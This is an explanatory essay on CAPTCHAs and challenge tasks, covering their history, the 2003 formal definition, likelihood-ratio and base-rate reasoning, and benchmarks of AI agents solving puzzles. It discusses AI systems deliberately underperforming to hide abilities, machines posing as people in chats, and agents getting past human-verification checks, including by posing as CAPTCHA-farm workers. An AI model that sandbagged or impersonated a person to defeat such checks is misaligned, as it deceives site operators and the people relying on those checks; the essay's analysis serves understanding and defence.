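# Can CAPTCHAs and challenge tasks tell humans from AI agents?

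## What are CAPTCHAs and challenge tasks meant to show?

A CAPTCHA is a test that a computer sets and marks automatically, meant to let people through and stop programs. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Most web users have seen CAPTCHAs as warped letters or grids of street photographs that appear before they can submit a form. CAPTCHAs are one kind of challenge task, which is a question or puzzle used to find out whether the respondent is a person or a machine.

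A website that offers free accounts has to decide within seconds whether each request comes from a person or from a program that could send a thousand more in the next minute. It handles many requests and can tolerate some mistakes, because an occasional program with an account does little harm. A person in a text chat who starts to wonder whether the other party is a machine can ask anything she likes and read the answers herself, but she has only one respondent to judge, so correct judgments about others can't make up for a mistake.

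Both problems arose at Yahoo! in 2000. Programs were joining the company's chat rooms and irritating people, for instance by pointing them to advertising sites. According to Baird and Popat (2002), in *Human Interactive Proofs and Document Image Analysis*, Yahoo!'s chief scientist, Udi Manber, took this "chat room problem" to researchers at Carnegie Mellon University that September. Their remedy was to test whether users were human at registration, rather than during conversation, to keep programs from entering the chat rooms.

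### From a human judge to a computer

The best-known ancestor of these tests is the imitation game, which Turing (1950) proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a less ambiguous one. An interrogator questions a man and a woman, who sit apart and give typewritten answers so that their voices don't reveal who they are, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. He expected that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

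That prediction concerns an average over many games, so it gives the person in the chat no rule for judging a particular respondent. Her task is also harder than that of Turing's interrogator, who can compare two players and knows that one of them is a machine. She has only one respondent, who may or may not be a machine.

A website cannot have a person question everyone who signs up, so a CAPTCHA uses a computer as the judge. That computer has to grade a test that computers are supposed to fail. Designers got around this by starting with the answer and generating the question from it. For example, a program can take the word "harbour", bend the letters and draw scratches across them. It already has the correct answer stored, while a visiting program receives only the picture and has to work out the word.

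The general idea is a little older than the puzzles. In a 1996 manuscript, *Verification of a human in the loop*, Naor proposed that a web service should make each user solve a small problem before it processes a request. The problem should be easy for people, but the best known programs should fail on "a non-negligible fraction of the instances", which need not be a majority.

The search engine AltaVista had a working CAPTCHA in 1997. Anyone could submit a web address for indexing, and some users had automated their submissions to push their own pages up the rankings. Andrei Broder and his colleagues at AltaVista built a filter that displayed distorted text. In April 1998, he and three co-inventors applied for a patent on the procedure, *Method for selectively restricting access to computer systems*. The server generates a string of random characters (the inventors thought eight were enough).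 It renders them in different fonts, stretches them, lets some overlap, runs them along a curved path and lays them over a confusing background such as a maze. It sends the picture with a scrambled code computed from the correct answer, the time, the request and a secret that only the server holds. The user's browser returns this code with the typed guess. The server recomputes the code from the guess and grants the request if the two codes match within five minutes. Otherwise it ends the connection "on the assumption an automated agent is operating".

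The inventors hoped to cut the abuse to "a manageable trickle". They did not expect to sort every visitor correctly, and anyone could still submit pages by hand, one at a time. An earlier test by AltaVista's parent company, Digital Equipment Corporation, also had a limited aim. Its 1996 online election poll required voters to click an American flag at a random spot on the screen before each vote, so that a person could not quickly vote many times. According to Broder, as reported by Baird and Popat, AltaVista's distorted text reduced spam submissions by "over 95%". This is good evidence that the filter worked for AltaVista, but the figure measures the drop in unwanted submissions, not the error rate for people or programs.

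Manber's request in 2000 led to the name CAPTCHA and a more ambitious specification. Manuel Blum, Luis von Ahn and John Langford at Carnegie Mellon wanted a test that a computer could generate and grade and that people could take quickly. They wanted it to accept virtually all people, reject virtually all machines, and resist attack for many years even if its algorithms were public. Their program GIMPY picked English words at random and displayed them warped and sometimes overlapping, and the user had to read some of them. Yahoo! made users pass a simplified version, with one word at a time, before they could use its chat rooms and other services.

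### The 2003 definition

Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) then gave a formal account in *CAPTCHA*, a paper addressed to cryptographers. One of its motivating cases was a November 1999 online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote for their own schools. Each school finished with more than 21,000 votes, with MIT ahead by 124, while no other school reached 1,000.

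The definition has one part about people and one about programs. A respondent's success on a test V is the probability that V accepts them when it draws a fresh puzzle at random. V is "(α, β)-human executable" if at least a share α of the human population has success greater than β. With α = 0.95 and β = 0.9, for example, at least 95 per cent of people would each have a more than 90 per cent chance of passing. Only measurement can establish such a claim, and von Ahn and colleagues point out that the result may depend on a group's language or sensory disabilities. Colour-blind people might do badly on a test that requires telling colours apart.

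A third number, η, is the success rate that programs should not exceed. Von Ahn and colleagues note that nobody could prove that no program can exceed this rate on a test people pass, because from a mechanistic point of view the human brain is itself a program that passes. They therefore borrowed a method from cryptographers, who assume that nobody can factor a very large number in reasonable time and then prove that breaking a given cipher would require doing so. They replaced factoring with an AI problem, which they call hard if no current program solves it with probability at least δ within a time τ, and if the AI community agrees that such a program is hard to find. A test V is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if it is (α, β)-human executable and if anyone with a program that passes V more often than η could use that program to solve the hard problem.

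In practice, this means that no known program passes at a rate above η, and a program that did would count as an advance in AI. Because the definition includes the word "current", a test can satisfy it one year and fail it the next as AI changes, even if the test's code stays the same.

The definition also requires a test to work even if an attacker knows everything about it except the random draw behind each puzzle. The authors imagine a test that shows the visitor a paragraph, taken either from a large secret book or from a text generator, and asks whether it makes sense. This might well have separated people from the programs of 2003, but it isn't a CAPTCHA, because anyone who got hold of the book could beat it without any progress in AI. The authors wanted a test based on understanding text, partly for the sake of people who cannot see or hear the usual puzzles. But programs were about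 as good at understanding text as at generating it, so the computer judging the test would have no advantage over the computer taking it.

A test need not separate people from programs cleanly in one round, because repetition widens any gap. Suppose that people pass a round 90 per cent of the time and the best program 10 per cent. A site that sets three fresh rounds, and accepts whoever passes at least two, admits about 97 per cent of people and fewer than 3 per cent of the program's attempts. In general, to push both kinds of error below ε a site needs a number of rounds of the order of

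ln(1/ε) / (β − η)²

The number of rounds needed rises quickly as the gap between people and programs shrinks, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. If the gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.1, the formula gives 64 times as many rounds, and real people have to sit through all of them. If programs do as well as people, no number of rounds can tell them apart.

### Useful either way?

Von Ahn and colleagues argued that a CAPTCHA is a "win-win situation" because either nobody breaks the test and it distinguishes people from computers, or somebody breaks it and solves a useful AI problem. They contrasted this with factoring, where a fast method would mainly be useful for breaking codes.

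The second win benefits AI research but not the website. By the time of the paper, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had already written a program that passed Yahoo!'s test about 80% of the time. Von Ahn and colleagues found this encouraging as progress in reading text, but it meant that Yahoo! was using a test that a program could usually pass.

The argument also depends on the proof that links the test to the AI problem. Without one, a program may pass by exploiting a quirk of the puzzles, and nobody would learn anything about vision. Yahoo!'s test had no such proof, as the authors acknowledge, although Mori and Malik maintained that their method was a significant advance in text recognition generally.

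The paper has a fair reply to the worry that programs will eventually solve every such problem. A CAPTCHA has to hold only while a visitor answers it, whereas an encrypted message may have to stay secret for decades. Once a program can solve one problem, the site can switch to another, and its earlier decisions are unaffected. This reply assumes that there will be other problems at which people still do better. For distorted text, such problems became scarce fairly quickly. *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (2005) found that computers matched or beat people at reading single characters under all the distortions then in common use, provided that the program already had each character's approximate position. The remaining difficulty for programs was finding where one letter stops and the next begins. By 2014 Google's own system could read the most difficult variant of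 distorted text with 99.8 per cent accuracy. In *Are you a robot?*, which announced Google's replacement, Shet (2014) conceded that such text was no longer a dependable test on its own.

### The main types

Distorted text was the standard form of CAPTCHA for more than a decade. The most widespread version, reCAPTCHA, began in 2007 as a project of von Ahn's team, and Google bought it in 2009. It showed visitors a test word with a known answer and a word from a scanned book that software had failed to read. By typing the second word, visitors helped transcribe the book.

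In an image grid, the visitor picks out the pictures that match a prompt. Lecture notes from Rutgers University describe the usual variants: a fixed grid of nine photographs, a grid in which a new photograph replaces each one the visitor clicks, and a single photograph cut into sixteen squares, where the visitor selects every square that contains part of an object such as a motorcycle. In a slider puzzle, the visitor drags a piece into its place in a picture, which suits touchscreens.

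Google's checkbox, introduced in 2014, asks visitors only to click beside the words "I'm not a robot". A program can easily do this. Software therefore assesses how the visitor behaves before, during and after the click, and shows a picture puzzle if the assessment is uncertain. According to *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3* (Liu, 2018), about half of users passed with the click alone.

That step was invisible scoring, which rates a visitor from background signals. The website decides how to use the score, and might require phone verification when it is low. This is not strictly a challenge task, since the visitor has nothing to answer. It also doesn't fit the 2003 definition, because Google doesn't disclose how its risk analysis works. The aim has also changed. Google's developer documentation, *reCAPTCHA v3*, defines a score of 1.0 as "very likely a good interaction" and 0.0 as "very likely a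 bot", but these are not opposites, since a person can abuse a website and a program can behave well on one.

### People, agents and results

Well-behaved programs are no longer rare. An AI agent is an AI model that acts in steps through software, such as a web browser, to carry out a task, often for its user. The AltaVista patent used "agent" for any script that mimicked a user's visits, but such a script could do only what its author had foreseen. In 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent got past a "Verify you are human" check from the web-security company Cloudflare by moving the cursor, clicking and waiting, according to the Rutgers University notes.

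Every CAPTCHA puzzle described so far is a human-easy task, meaning that most people can do it and its designers expect machines to fail. Other challenges are machine-easy tasks, which machines can do and unaided people cannot, at least not in the time allowed. An example is adding up a long column of figures in two seconds. Turing had remarked that arithmetic would expose a man who posed as a machine. The person in the chat might set a machine-easy task in the hope that a machine will reveal itself by succeeding.

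Passing therefore means opposite things in the two kinds of task, so it is safer to call results positive or negative, as doctors do. Here, a positive result points to a machine, and a negative result gives no sign of one.

| | Respondent passes | Respondent fails or declines |
|---|---|---|
| Human-easy task | negative | positive |
| Machine-easy task | positive | negative |

A website that opens an account after someone solves a CAPTCHA is acting on a negative result, meaning that the test did not detect a machine. A person in a chat does the same when they stop worrying that they are talking to an AI because the other party could not do a sum.

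## What does passing or failing a challenge prove?

A pass shows that the respondent can do the task with whatever help they had, unless they made a lucky guess. A failure shows much less, because people and machines that can do the task may still misread the instructions, run out of time, decline to answer or fail on purpose.

Two kinds of task, each of which can be passed or failed, give four outcomes. One possibility in the table is a relay, which means handing a challenge to someone or something else to solve.

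| Task and outcome | What it shows | Who could have produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Human-easy, passed (negative result) | The respondent can do the task, perhaps with help | A person; a machine that is good enough at the task; a machine that relayed it to a person |
| Human-easy, not passed (positive result) | The respondent did not display the ability | A machine that cannot do the task; a person who slipped up, could not see or hear the puzzle, or refused |
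| Machine-easy, passed (positive result) | The respondent can do the task in the time allowed, perhaps with help | A machine; a person using a machine |
| Machine-easy, not passed (negative result) | The respondent did not display the ability | An unaided person; a machine that made a mistake, declined or hid its ability |

The last column lists both a person and a machine in every row, so no outcome alone shows which one took the challenge. The strength of an outcome as evidence depends on how often people and machines each produce it.

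### Likelihood ratios

Doctors have the same difficulty with medical tests, since some healthy patients test positive and some sick ones test negative. They measure the strength of a result by its likelihood ratio, which Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009), in *Likelihood ratios*, define as the probability of the result in a patient with the disease divided by its probability in someone without it. For a challenge task, the comparison is between people and machines:

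likelihood ratio = P(outcome | person) / P(outcome | machine)

An outcome that people produce five times as often as machines favours a person by a ratio of 5 to 1, and the same applies in reverse for machines. An outcome that is equally common in both groups is no evidence either way. As a rule of thumb for doctors, Parikh and colleagues call a ratio above 10 large and often conclusive, 5 to 10 moderate, 2 to 5 small and 1 to 2 minimal.

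*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on tasks meant to be easy for humans, people passed 93.3 per cent of the time on average and the best agent tested passed 40 per cent. At those rates, a pass favours a person by about 2.3 to 1. The agent failed 60 per cent of the time and people 6.7 per cent, so a failure favours a machine by about 9 to 1. On the doctors' scale, a failure is moderate evidence of a machine, but a pass, which a website relies on when it opens an account, is small evidence of a person.

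This calculation leaves out people who give up or refuse. Suppose 15 per cent of people do so, the site counts them as failing, and the rest pass as often as before. The share of people who fail rises from 6.7 to 20.7 per cent (the 15 per cent who give up or refuse, plus 6.7 per cent of the other 85 per cent). A machine is then only 2.9 times as likely as a person to fail.

Now suppose that agents pass 90 per cent of the time. Agents' pass rate on the whole set of puzzles may be different, but the assumption isn't far-fetched. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models already passed 80 to 90 per cent of the puzzles of one type, in which the solver swaps two cells of a grid to complete a row. At 90 per cent, a pass is worth 1.04 to 1, which is almost no evidence. With the same refusals as before, a non-pass now favours a person rather than an agent, by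 about 2 to 1, because only 10 per cent of agents fail to pass, against 20.7 per cent of people.

| Assumptions | A pass favours | A non-pass favours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents pass 40%, nobody declines | a person, 2.3 to 1 | a machine, 9 to 1 |
| Agents pass 40%, 15% of people decline | a person, 2.0 to 1 | a machine, 2.9 to 1 |
| Agents pass 90%, nobody declines | a person, 1.04 to 1 | a machine, 1.5 to 1 |
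| Agents pass 90%, 15% of people decline | a machine, 1.1 to 1 | a person, 2.1 to 1 |

Under the assumptions in the last row, a site that kept turning away everyone who didn't pass would turn away people at twice the rate it turned away agents.

Tasks that are easy for machines but hard for people have a different weakness, which is that some machines may practise deliberate underperformance, doing worse than they can or declining the task to hide an ability. Suppose machines pass such a task 99 per cent of the time when they try, and people pass it 1 per cent of the time. If every machine tries, people are 99 times as likely as machines to fail, so a failure is excellent evidence of a person. If, for illustration, half of the machines deliberately fail, 50.5 per cent of machines fail overall, and people are only about twice as likely as machines to fail.

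| Share of machines that hide their ability | A failure favours a person by | A pass favours a machine by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
| Half | 2 to 1 | 49.5 to 1 |
| 95% | 1.04 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If machines hide their ability, a pass is still much better evidence than a failure. Hiding makes passes less common among machines but no more common among people, so a pass still suggests a machine. That evidence would be weaker if people got help. If one person in five secretly used a chatbot that passes 99 per cent of the time, a pass would favour a machine by only about 5 to 1, even if no machine hid its ability.

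Failing a challenge is limited evidence that the test-taker is human, because machines can fail on purpose. If a share h of machines do so, then even if every person fails, people are at most 1/h times as likely to fail as machines, however well designed the task is. If one machine in ten fails on purpose, people are at most ten times as likely to fail.

An agent's honest mistakes also limit how strongly a failure can point to a person. *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that is easy for machines, built for websites that want to admit AI agents and keep people out. The respondent reads three linked technical narratives, averaging about 500 words each, and has 15 seconds to answer a question on each. The agent tested, Claude Code, had no reason to hide that it was an AI. It answered in a median of 7.1 seconds and stayed within the time limit in 18 of 20 sessions. However,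 a wrong answer also ended a session, and the test recorded only 47 of the 60 rounds that 20 complete sessions would have had. Each session has three rounds, so at least five sessions must have failed to account for the 13 missing rounds. If a willing agent fails a quarter of the time, a failure favours a person by at most 4 to 1, even if every person fails.

A pass on this task looks much more informative. Xu and colleagues calculate from published reading and typing speeds that a person would need at least 148 seconds a round just to read an average narrative and type the answer. They did not test the task on people, and the calculation assumes that a person reads every word, so somebody who skimmed for the answer might be quicker. Even so, the gap between 15 seconds and 148 is large.

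All these ratios can change drastically with the group of people and machines tested. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), an essay on the mathematics of detecting AI-written text, describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English exam essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3 per cent of these human-written essays as AI-written. When people are flagged that often, a flag can't favour a machine author by more than about 1.6 to 1, even if the detectors catch every machine. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the detectors flagged only 11.6 per cent.

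Schnell contrasts this result with one from Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for the essays in one graduate admissions exam. Their detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly and showed no sign of disadvantaging non-native writers. The two results are compatible because they come from different detectors, essays and writers. Anyone who applies a pass rate from a published test to their own respondents is therefore assuming that those respondents resemble the ones in the test.

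### Base rates

A likelihood ratio is not the probability that the respondent is a person. That also depends on the base rate, which here means how common people and machines are among respondents before anyone tests them. It is easiest to combine the two as odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Suppose a site uses the task that people pass 93.3 per cent of the time and agents 40 per cent, and that agents make 900 of every 1,000 attempts to sign up. About 360 of the agents' attempts succeed, as do about 93 of the 100 by people, so people get about 21 per cent of the 453 new accounts. If people instead make 900 of the 1,000 attempts, they get 840 of 880 accounts, or about 95 per cent. People are about 2.3 times as likely as agents to pass in both cases, but their share of the accounts also depends on how many of the attempts they make.

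The probability that a positive result is correct varies just as much, depending on how common AI use is. Schnell imagines a detector that flags 95 per cent of AI-written essays and 5 per cent of human ones. If half of all essays are AI-written, a flagged essay has a 95 per cent chance of being AI-written. If only 1 per cent are, the chance is about 16 per cent. *Empirical Bayes Methods, Evidentialism, and the Inferential Roles They Play* attributes the common mistake here to confusing how strongly a result supports a conclusion with how probable the conclusion then is.

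Good base rates are hard to find. Automated systems made 57.4 per cent of requests for web content in June 2026, according to Cloudflare figures reported by PPC Land. Using this figure in the formula for a sign-up page would be a mistake, because it measures requests and a single program can make thousands. Many of the programs also never visit a sign-up page. The security firm HUMAN Security estimates that crawlers collecting training data make up 67.5 per cent of AI-driven traffic (cited in Fortune, 2026).

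The share of traffic that comes from bots also varies by place and over time. PPC Land reports that bots account for 14.9 per cent of traffic in India and 9.2 per cent in Mexico. According to HUMAN Security figures reported by Fortune, traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew almost eightyfold in a year. In March 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive still did not expect bots to exceed half of traffic until the end of 2027. A site is better off estimating the base rate from its own records, for instance by checking later how many new accounts were automated.

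A person in a chat has no such records. She needs to know what share of the respondents who would write to her in this way, on this subject, are machines, but she can only guess. It is sensible to try a low guess and a high one and check whether both lead to the same conclusion. Parikh and colleagues recommend this to doctors who are unsure how common a disease is among patients like theirs.

### Why repeating a test may not help

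Repeating a weak test can seem to produce strong evidence, because likelihood ratios multiply. Parikh and colleagues combine three eye examinations with ratios of 6.25, 20 and 20, which raises the patient's probability of glaucoma from 2.5 to 98.7 per cent. The extra CAPTCHA rounds that von Ahn and colleagues proposed rely on the same multiplication.

The multiplication is valid only if the results are independent, so that among respondents of one kind, the result of one test doesn't change the chances for the next. (Two of the three eye examinations look for damage to the same nerve fibres, so even the 98.7 per cent is probably too high.) Extra rounds help against a program that has a one-in-ten chance of passing each new puzzle, because it will pass two in a row only once in a hundred attempts. They don't help against a group of programs in which one in ten always passes and the rest never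 do. In both cases the average pass rate for one puzzle is 10 per cent, but 10 per cent of the programs in the mixed group will still get through however many rounds are added.

Deliberate underperformance produces this kind of mixture, because a machine with a policy of failing arithmetic will fail every sum. If half of the machines hide their ability on the machine-easy task, one failure favours a person by 1.96 to 1. Ten failures in a row favour a person by only 1.8 to 1, because about 90 per cent of people fail all ten rounds and so do half of the machines. Treating the failures as independent would wrongly give more than 800 to 1. The ten failures are slightly weaker evidence than one because nearly all the machines that try will pass the first round, and the other nine rounds mainly give people more chances to pass one by luck.

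People's failures can share a cause too. Somebody who cannot see a puzzle, or objects to such puzzles on principle, won't pass the next one either. If agents pass 40 per cent of the time and 15 per cent of people decline every challenge, one non-pass favours an agent by 2.9 to 1, but two in a row favour an agent by only 2.3 to 1. Four in a row slightly favour a person, because an agent that fails independently each time will probably pass at least one of the four, while people who decline the first will also decline the rest.

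Even a rare shared cause of error can greatly weaken the evidence from repeated results that agree. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models a police line-up. In a fair line-up, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one 13 per cent. But 1 per cent of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, and in these each witness picks him 90 per cent of the time whether or not he is guilty. Starting from even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95 per cent. Eventually each additional witness lowers it, because a long unanimous run is more typical of a biased line-up than of a fair one. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

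Gunn and colleagues also describe a case in which a faulty test is less accurate but still useful. As results accumulate, confidence falls at first and then climbs again. The equivalent for a machine-easy task would be a machine that hides its ability imperfectly and sometimes gives a correct answer. Repeating the task helps against such a machine, but not against one that refuses every time.

### Could a machine give any answer that a person could?

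If machines can produce everything that people can produce through some channel, such as a text chat, then any answer sent through it could have come from a machine, and no answer proves that the sender is a person. We call this the inclusion argument because the possible machine answers include every possible human answer.

Schnell's mathematics is about essays, but it also applies to challenges. Let P_H(x) be the probability that a person gives the answer x, and P_M(x) the probability that a machine does. If the respondent could initially be either, x proves that the respondent is a person only when P_H(x) is above zero and P_M(x) is exactly zero. An answer that is merely unusual for a machine isn't proof. Similarly, only an answer that no person could give proves that the respondent is a machine. Under inclusion, machines can give every answer that people can, so no answer can prove that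 the respondent is a person. Some answers may still prove that it is a machine, because machines may be able to do things that people can't.

The same mathematics gives the error rate of an ideal judge, who knows both sets of probabilities perfectly. For each answer she picks the likelier source, so she goes wrong whenever the less likely one sent it. If people and machines are equally common, her average error is

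½ × Σ min{P_H(x), P_M(x)}

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The sum measures how far the two distributions overlap. If they are identical, the error is one half and she might as well toss a coin. If no answer is possible for both, the error is zero. A real judge can fall short of this ideal but cannot beat it.

When machines can give every answer that people can, no answer proves that a person sent it, but an answer can still be strong evidence. If people give an answer half the time and machines give it once in a million times, that answer favours a person by 500,000 to 1. An answer is worthless as evidence only if machines give it as often as people do.

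There is some evidence that machine answers still contain clues to their source, even if a judge misses them. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) collected answers from people and two GPT models to questions about short stories involving irony, deception or misunderstanding, then showed them to judges in pairs, one human and one machine. A judge might fail to tell the two apart because the texts contain no clues or because she misses them. To find out which, the researchers trained a simple statistical classifier on features such as length, punctuation and typing errors. It separated human from machine answers with 98.3 per cent accuracy for GPT-4 and 92.5 per cent for GPT-5.

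Human judges missed much of this. On a scale where 0 means guessing, their score for picking out the machine's answer fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5, and their score for picking out the person's answer fell from 1.10 to 0.27. GPT-5 scored about 2 on both tasks when it was the judge. So people's failure to spot a machine is poor evidence that its answers can't be told apart from a person's. The same caution applies to *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), in which 786 people worked with teammates by text and did no better than chance at telling which were AI.

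The 92.5 per cent figure is weaker evidence against inclusion than it looks. The classifier always had a human answer and a machine answer to compare, whereas a person in a chat has only one respondent. More importantly, the figure reflects how GPT-5 wrote when it wasn't pretending to be a person, and the inclusion argument is about how a machine can write. Two of the most useful clues were punctuation and typing errors, and anyone can instruct a model to punctuate loosely and make mistakes, so the measured ratio may not hold for machines trying to pass as people.

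A website has to deal with the programs that exist, and they may not be able to do a task that nobody has trained or tuned them for. This is true even if, as von Ahn and colleagues pointed out, the brain is a kind of program and a program that passes any human-easy test is therefore possible. Liu and colleagues designed 27 new types of puzzle to exploit this gap, including jigsaws whose pieces have to be dragged into place and shapes that are visible only when they move. People passed 98.8 per cent of the time and the best agent 5.9 per cent, so a person was about 17 times as likely to pass as that agent.

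Part of that gap arises because Liu and colleagues kept a puzzle type only if one model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed fewer than 30 per cent of a trial set. Still, five other models that played no part in the selection all scored 5.9 per cent or less. The more serious limitation is that the figures describe the models available at the time of the tests. Newer models have appeared since, and the ratio of 17 to 1 holds only while the agents visiting a site remain this bad at the puzzles.

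Cost is another obstacle for agents. The best agent in this test cost $3,122 to run, or at least $100 for each puzzle it passed. Nobody would pay that to open thousands of free email accounts, but a fraudster seeking a large bank transfer from one victim might well. Passing the same task can therefore be good evidence at one site, and poor evidence at another, that a visitor is human.

Time limits work in a similar way. People took 31 seconds on average, while some models took 16 to 77 minutes on a single complex puzzle. A two-minute limit would have shut those models out even if they had always found the right answer. It would also shut out some slow people, and it stops working once the models get faster.

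A program can pass a challenge by relaying the puzzle to a paid person and sending back that person's answer. To the website, the program then appears able to solve any puzzle the hired person can, without any progress in AI. New types of puzzle don't prevent this, but a tight time limit may if the handover takes long enough.

Schnell points out that the best strategy for choosing each question based on earlier answers is never worse than the best fixed list of questions, and may be much better. Choosing questions this way can strengthen the evidence, but the inclusion argument still applies if a machine can hold any conversation that a person can. Changing the channel to a meeting in person avoids that argument for now, because a machine would have to produce much more than text.

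A machine can always fail a machine-easy task as a person would, since any program can print a wrong answer or nothing at all. That hardly needs testing, so the only open question is how often machines do fail, including on purpose.

### When a negative result carries weight

Passing a task that is easy for humans is good evidence of a person if the machines likely to attempt it rarely pass within the time allowed and at a price their operators would pay. The pass rates must be recent and come from the same type of puzzle. On the site where agents make 900 of every 1,000 attempts, the new puzzles from Liu and colleagues would raise the share of accounts that go to people from 21 per cent to about 65 per cent. That would be a large improvement for a free service, but a bank would need a much higher share.

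Passing a challenge can rule out some kinds of software without proving that the sender is a person. Passing AltaVista's distorted-text test showed that the sender of a web address wasn't one of the simple scripts then flooding the site, which was all AltaVista needed to know.

Failing a task that is easy for machines is good evidence of a person when machines have a reason to pass and seldom make mistakes. A website that admits only AI agents can expect them to try to pass, so a failure there suggests a person, or at least a poor agent. A machine posing as a person in a chat has a reason to fail. If nine in ten such machines would deliberately get a sum wrong, a person is at most about 1.1 times as likely as a machine to give a wrong answer.

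## Do AI agents still fail tasks that people find easy?

Agents still fail more often than people do, though the gap is smaller than in 2025 and depends heavily on the task. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested people and AI models on the same 4,000 puzzles. People passed 94.1 per cent, and the best commercial model tested, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, passed 69.2 per cent. The models did as well as people on a few types of puzzle and nearly always failed on a few others.

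A site needs pass rates like these to estimate the likelihood ratio of a pass, but they are easy to misread because each rate depends on the model, the software that lets it see and click a web page, the limit on time or steps, and the set of puzzles. Changing any of these can move the rate by tens of percentage points.

### Tests from 2025

The best agent in Open CaptchaWorld, OpenAI's o3, scored 40 per cent, but that figure comes from only 20 puzzles. Luo and colleagues made 225 puzzles of 20 types but tested each agent on each type only once. So o3 passed about 8 puzzles, which is compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 20 to 64 per cent. The paper's breakdown by type also doesn't quite match its totals. It lists o3 as passing seven types and o1, an earlier OpenAI model, as passing five, although o1's overall score was 5 per cent.

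Still, no agent came near the 93.3 per cent that people achieved. Luo and colleagues gave nine models control of a browser through an open-source program called Browser Use. After o3, the best were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 25 per cent each. Every agent failed nine of the 20 puzzle types, including one that lets the solver click anywhere on a picture except on a cartoon character.

In several of its failures, o3 reasoned correctly in writing but clicked in the wrong place. In a puzzle about marking the end of a path, it correctly concluded that the dot belonged at the end but repeatedly clicked near the centre. In a slider puzzle, it identified the goal but couldn't work out how far to drag the piece. The whole run cost $66.40, or roughly $8 for each puzzle passed.

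A few months later, *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported a much higher score using an older model. Its system, Halligan, turns each puzzle into a search for the answer that best fits the instructions, and uses GPT-4o to compare the candidates. Halligan solved 1,577 of 2,600 challenges (60.7 per cent) across 26 types of CAPTCHA, without any training on them. GPT-4o had passed only 5.7 per cent of the time in Open CaptchaWorld. The two sets of puzzles differ, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the software around the model, but the 5.7 per cent score alone badly understated what GPT-4o could help to do.

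Misread instructions accounted for only 3.6 per cent of Halligan's failures, according to the results page for *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*. Another 27.4 per cent were near misses, such as a slider a few pixels out or a count that was wrong by one. Halligan took a median of 4.5 seconds to compose an answer and 6.3 seconds to carry it out, while people take between 3.1 and 42 seconds. A time limit short enough to stop Halligan would therefore have stopped many people too.

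Teoh and colleagues also tested Halligan on CAPTCHAs from live websites. They got these by having it pose as a worker at "CAPTCHA farms", businesses that pay people to solve other people's CAPTCHAs. Over 30 days, it solved 70.6 per cent of previously unseen visual challenges.

General-purpose agents did worse on a real CAPTCHA. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* describes 75 trials on Google's demonstration page for reCAPTCHA v2, with three models that were current in late 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 60 per cent of its trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56 per cent and GPT-5 in 28 per cent. (Roundtable builds systems for proving that a user is human, so it has a commercial interest in the weakness of CAPTCHAs.)

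Those rates are higher than the agents' success rates on single puzzles, because each agent could try at least five puzzles per trial. On a fixed grid of nine photographs, the three models passed between 23 and 56 per cent of puzzles. When new photographs replaced the ones they clicked, they passed between 2 and 21 per cent. On a single photograph cut into sixteen squares, none passed more than 2 per cent. Roundtable did not test people on the puzzles, though its researchers say they themselves find the sixteen-square ones easier than the others.

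Some of these failures had little to do with recognizing images. When new photographs appeared, agents often treated the change as an error and undid correct clicks. GPT-5 generated far more reasoning before each step than the other two models, and it clicked and unclicked the same squares until the challenge timed out. Roundtable had told every agent to double-check its answer in a separate step before submitting it, which probably made the problem worse.

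### Higher scores in 2026, and a stricter rule

By 2026, researchers were training models specifically on CAPTCHAs. *CaptchaMind* (May 2026) describes a solver trained on computer-generated puzzles and reports success rates of 82.9 per cent on eight types of generated puzzle and 71.0 per cent on real-world examples.

A month later, *HLL* ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification"; Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave evidence that a general-purpose model could reach similar levels without such training. It tested eight models on ten families of puzzles in a simulator, with up to 20 minutes for each attempt. On clean pages, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90.0 per cent on average. Four of the models read every piece of distorted text correctly. Most of the models did worst at clicking small icons in a given order, where Claude Opus 4.6 managed 55.5 per cent and no other model exceeded 32.5 per cent.

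Song and colleagues then surrounded the puzzles with ordinary web content and decoy buttons. In other runs, they made the puzzles harder, with smaller slider handles, less tolerance for error and more look-alike options. Finally, they required a valid process trace, which is a record of how the agent did the task, such as its clicks and drags. The last two settings cover only some of the ten families, so the table gives each model's clean-setting score on the same families in brackets.

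| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Valid trace required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% (97.8%) | 23.8% (88.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% (73.7%) | 45.0% (71.3%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% (79.2%) | 26.3% (65.8%) |
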